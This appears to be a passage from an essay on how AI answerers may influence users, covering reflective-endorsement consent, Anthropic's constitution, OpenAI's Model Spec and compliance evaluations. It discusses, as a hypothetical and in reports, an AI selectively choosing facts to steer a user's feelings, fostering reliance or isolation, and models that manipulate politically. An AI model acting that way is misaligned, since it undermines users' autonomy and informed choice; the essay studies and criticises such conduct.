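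An asker can approve of a method without knowing where it will lead. Someone who enrols in a philosophy course agrees to have her opinions challenged, but not to any particular conclusion. Ana could similarly agree to see the full figures and hear from two former patients, one happy and one not. She would be much less likely to agree to an answerer choosing which facts to mention based on how it wanted her to feel. Before the later Ana gives her approval, she should learn what the answerer did, including what it left out. If she has stopped hoping for a cure, she may say she is content, then change her mind when she discovers that 60% of patients get relief.

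This version of the rule still has drawbacks. Shemmer's bigot, or someone deep in a conspiracy theory, may refuse any method that might change them. The answerer can tell such people the truth when they ask, but it can't set out to reform them. Other people will agree in advance to whatever the AI thinks best, so their earlier self's approval no longer rules out any method.

Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD requires approval from every self that a person might become, so it would often allow only inaction. Requiring approval from only two actual selves is less demanding.

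Over months of conversation, it also becomes unclear which earlier self to ask, since last month's answers may already have influenced the Ana who consents today. As a simple precaution, the answerer could keep a record of her views. The answerer could then remind her that in March she thought lasting damage would be three times as bad as relief would be good, say that she now talks as if they were about equal, and ask what changed. If she can point to something she learned, the shift is probably fine, but if she is surprised, she can reconsider before Thursday.

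### Developers' written rules

AI companies have begun to publish rules about influence, and one company's rules use reflective endorsement explicitly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. (Joe Carlsmith, who imagined Galaxy Joe, is one of the two lead authors.) It tells Claude not to encourage excessive reliance on itself, and defines acceptable reliance as the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can simply supply it, unless she has said that she wants to improve her own skills. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

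This is a much narrower use of the idea than making it the standard for every answer. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh a person's long-term well-being alongside her immediate request, her deeper aims and her right to make decisions about her own life. Askell and colleagues have Claude draw on what people already know about being a good presence in someone's life: that flattery, manipulation and fostering isolation do damage, and that moralising and paternalism are disrespectful. They don't specify how long the imagined reflection lasts or what the person learns during it. Those judgements are easier to apply than a formula, and they also restrain an answerer that thinks it knows what Ana would want if she were wiser.

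OpenAI relies more on direct limits. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) commits to not letting anyone use the models for manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. That version also added a section called "Respect real-world ties", which, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, discourages language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. The section has the Spec's highest level of authority, so neither users nor the businesses that build on the models can turn it off. Under Anthropic's wording, whether reliance is acceptable depends on what the person would endorse, whereas a fixed rule against encouraging reliance applies even to someone who would endorse it.

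Other passages concern the goals behind an answer. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes an earlier version, which called for models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising replies for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does her no good. It also explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, which the company doesn't want its models to pursue autonomously. This is a sensible precaution against an answerer with plans for Ana, though "the user's benefit" still needs to be interpreted.

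OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* lists the new version's five organising values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Agency and care can conflict when Ana asks for reassurance but needs figures.

Models don't always follow such rules, and Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should report how closely their models do. OpenAI has published one such test, described by Guo and Wolfe (2026) in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*. They wrote 596 short prompts covering the text-based parts of the Spec and had another OpenAI model grade the replies. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. They advise against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the test doesn't weight rules by importance.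 The prompts were also simple and everyday, and the team has yet to add longer conversations, where gradual influence would be most likely to appear.

An outside audit, *SpecEval* (2025), tested 16 models from six developers, again with language models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution at the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules but did worse on avoiding political manipulation, so a good average can hide a weakness in the rules that matter most for limiting influence. Both models are now old, and their successors may behave differently.

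Neither test can show whether people rely on a model in ways they would endorse on reflection, because no user gave a verdict. To find out, developers would have to return to people who had used the model for months, tell them how their skills and friendships had changed, and ask whether they still approved. Some might approve only because they had grown used to depending on it, so developers would also need to ask them at the start.
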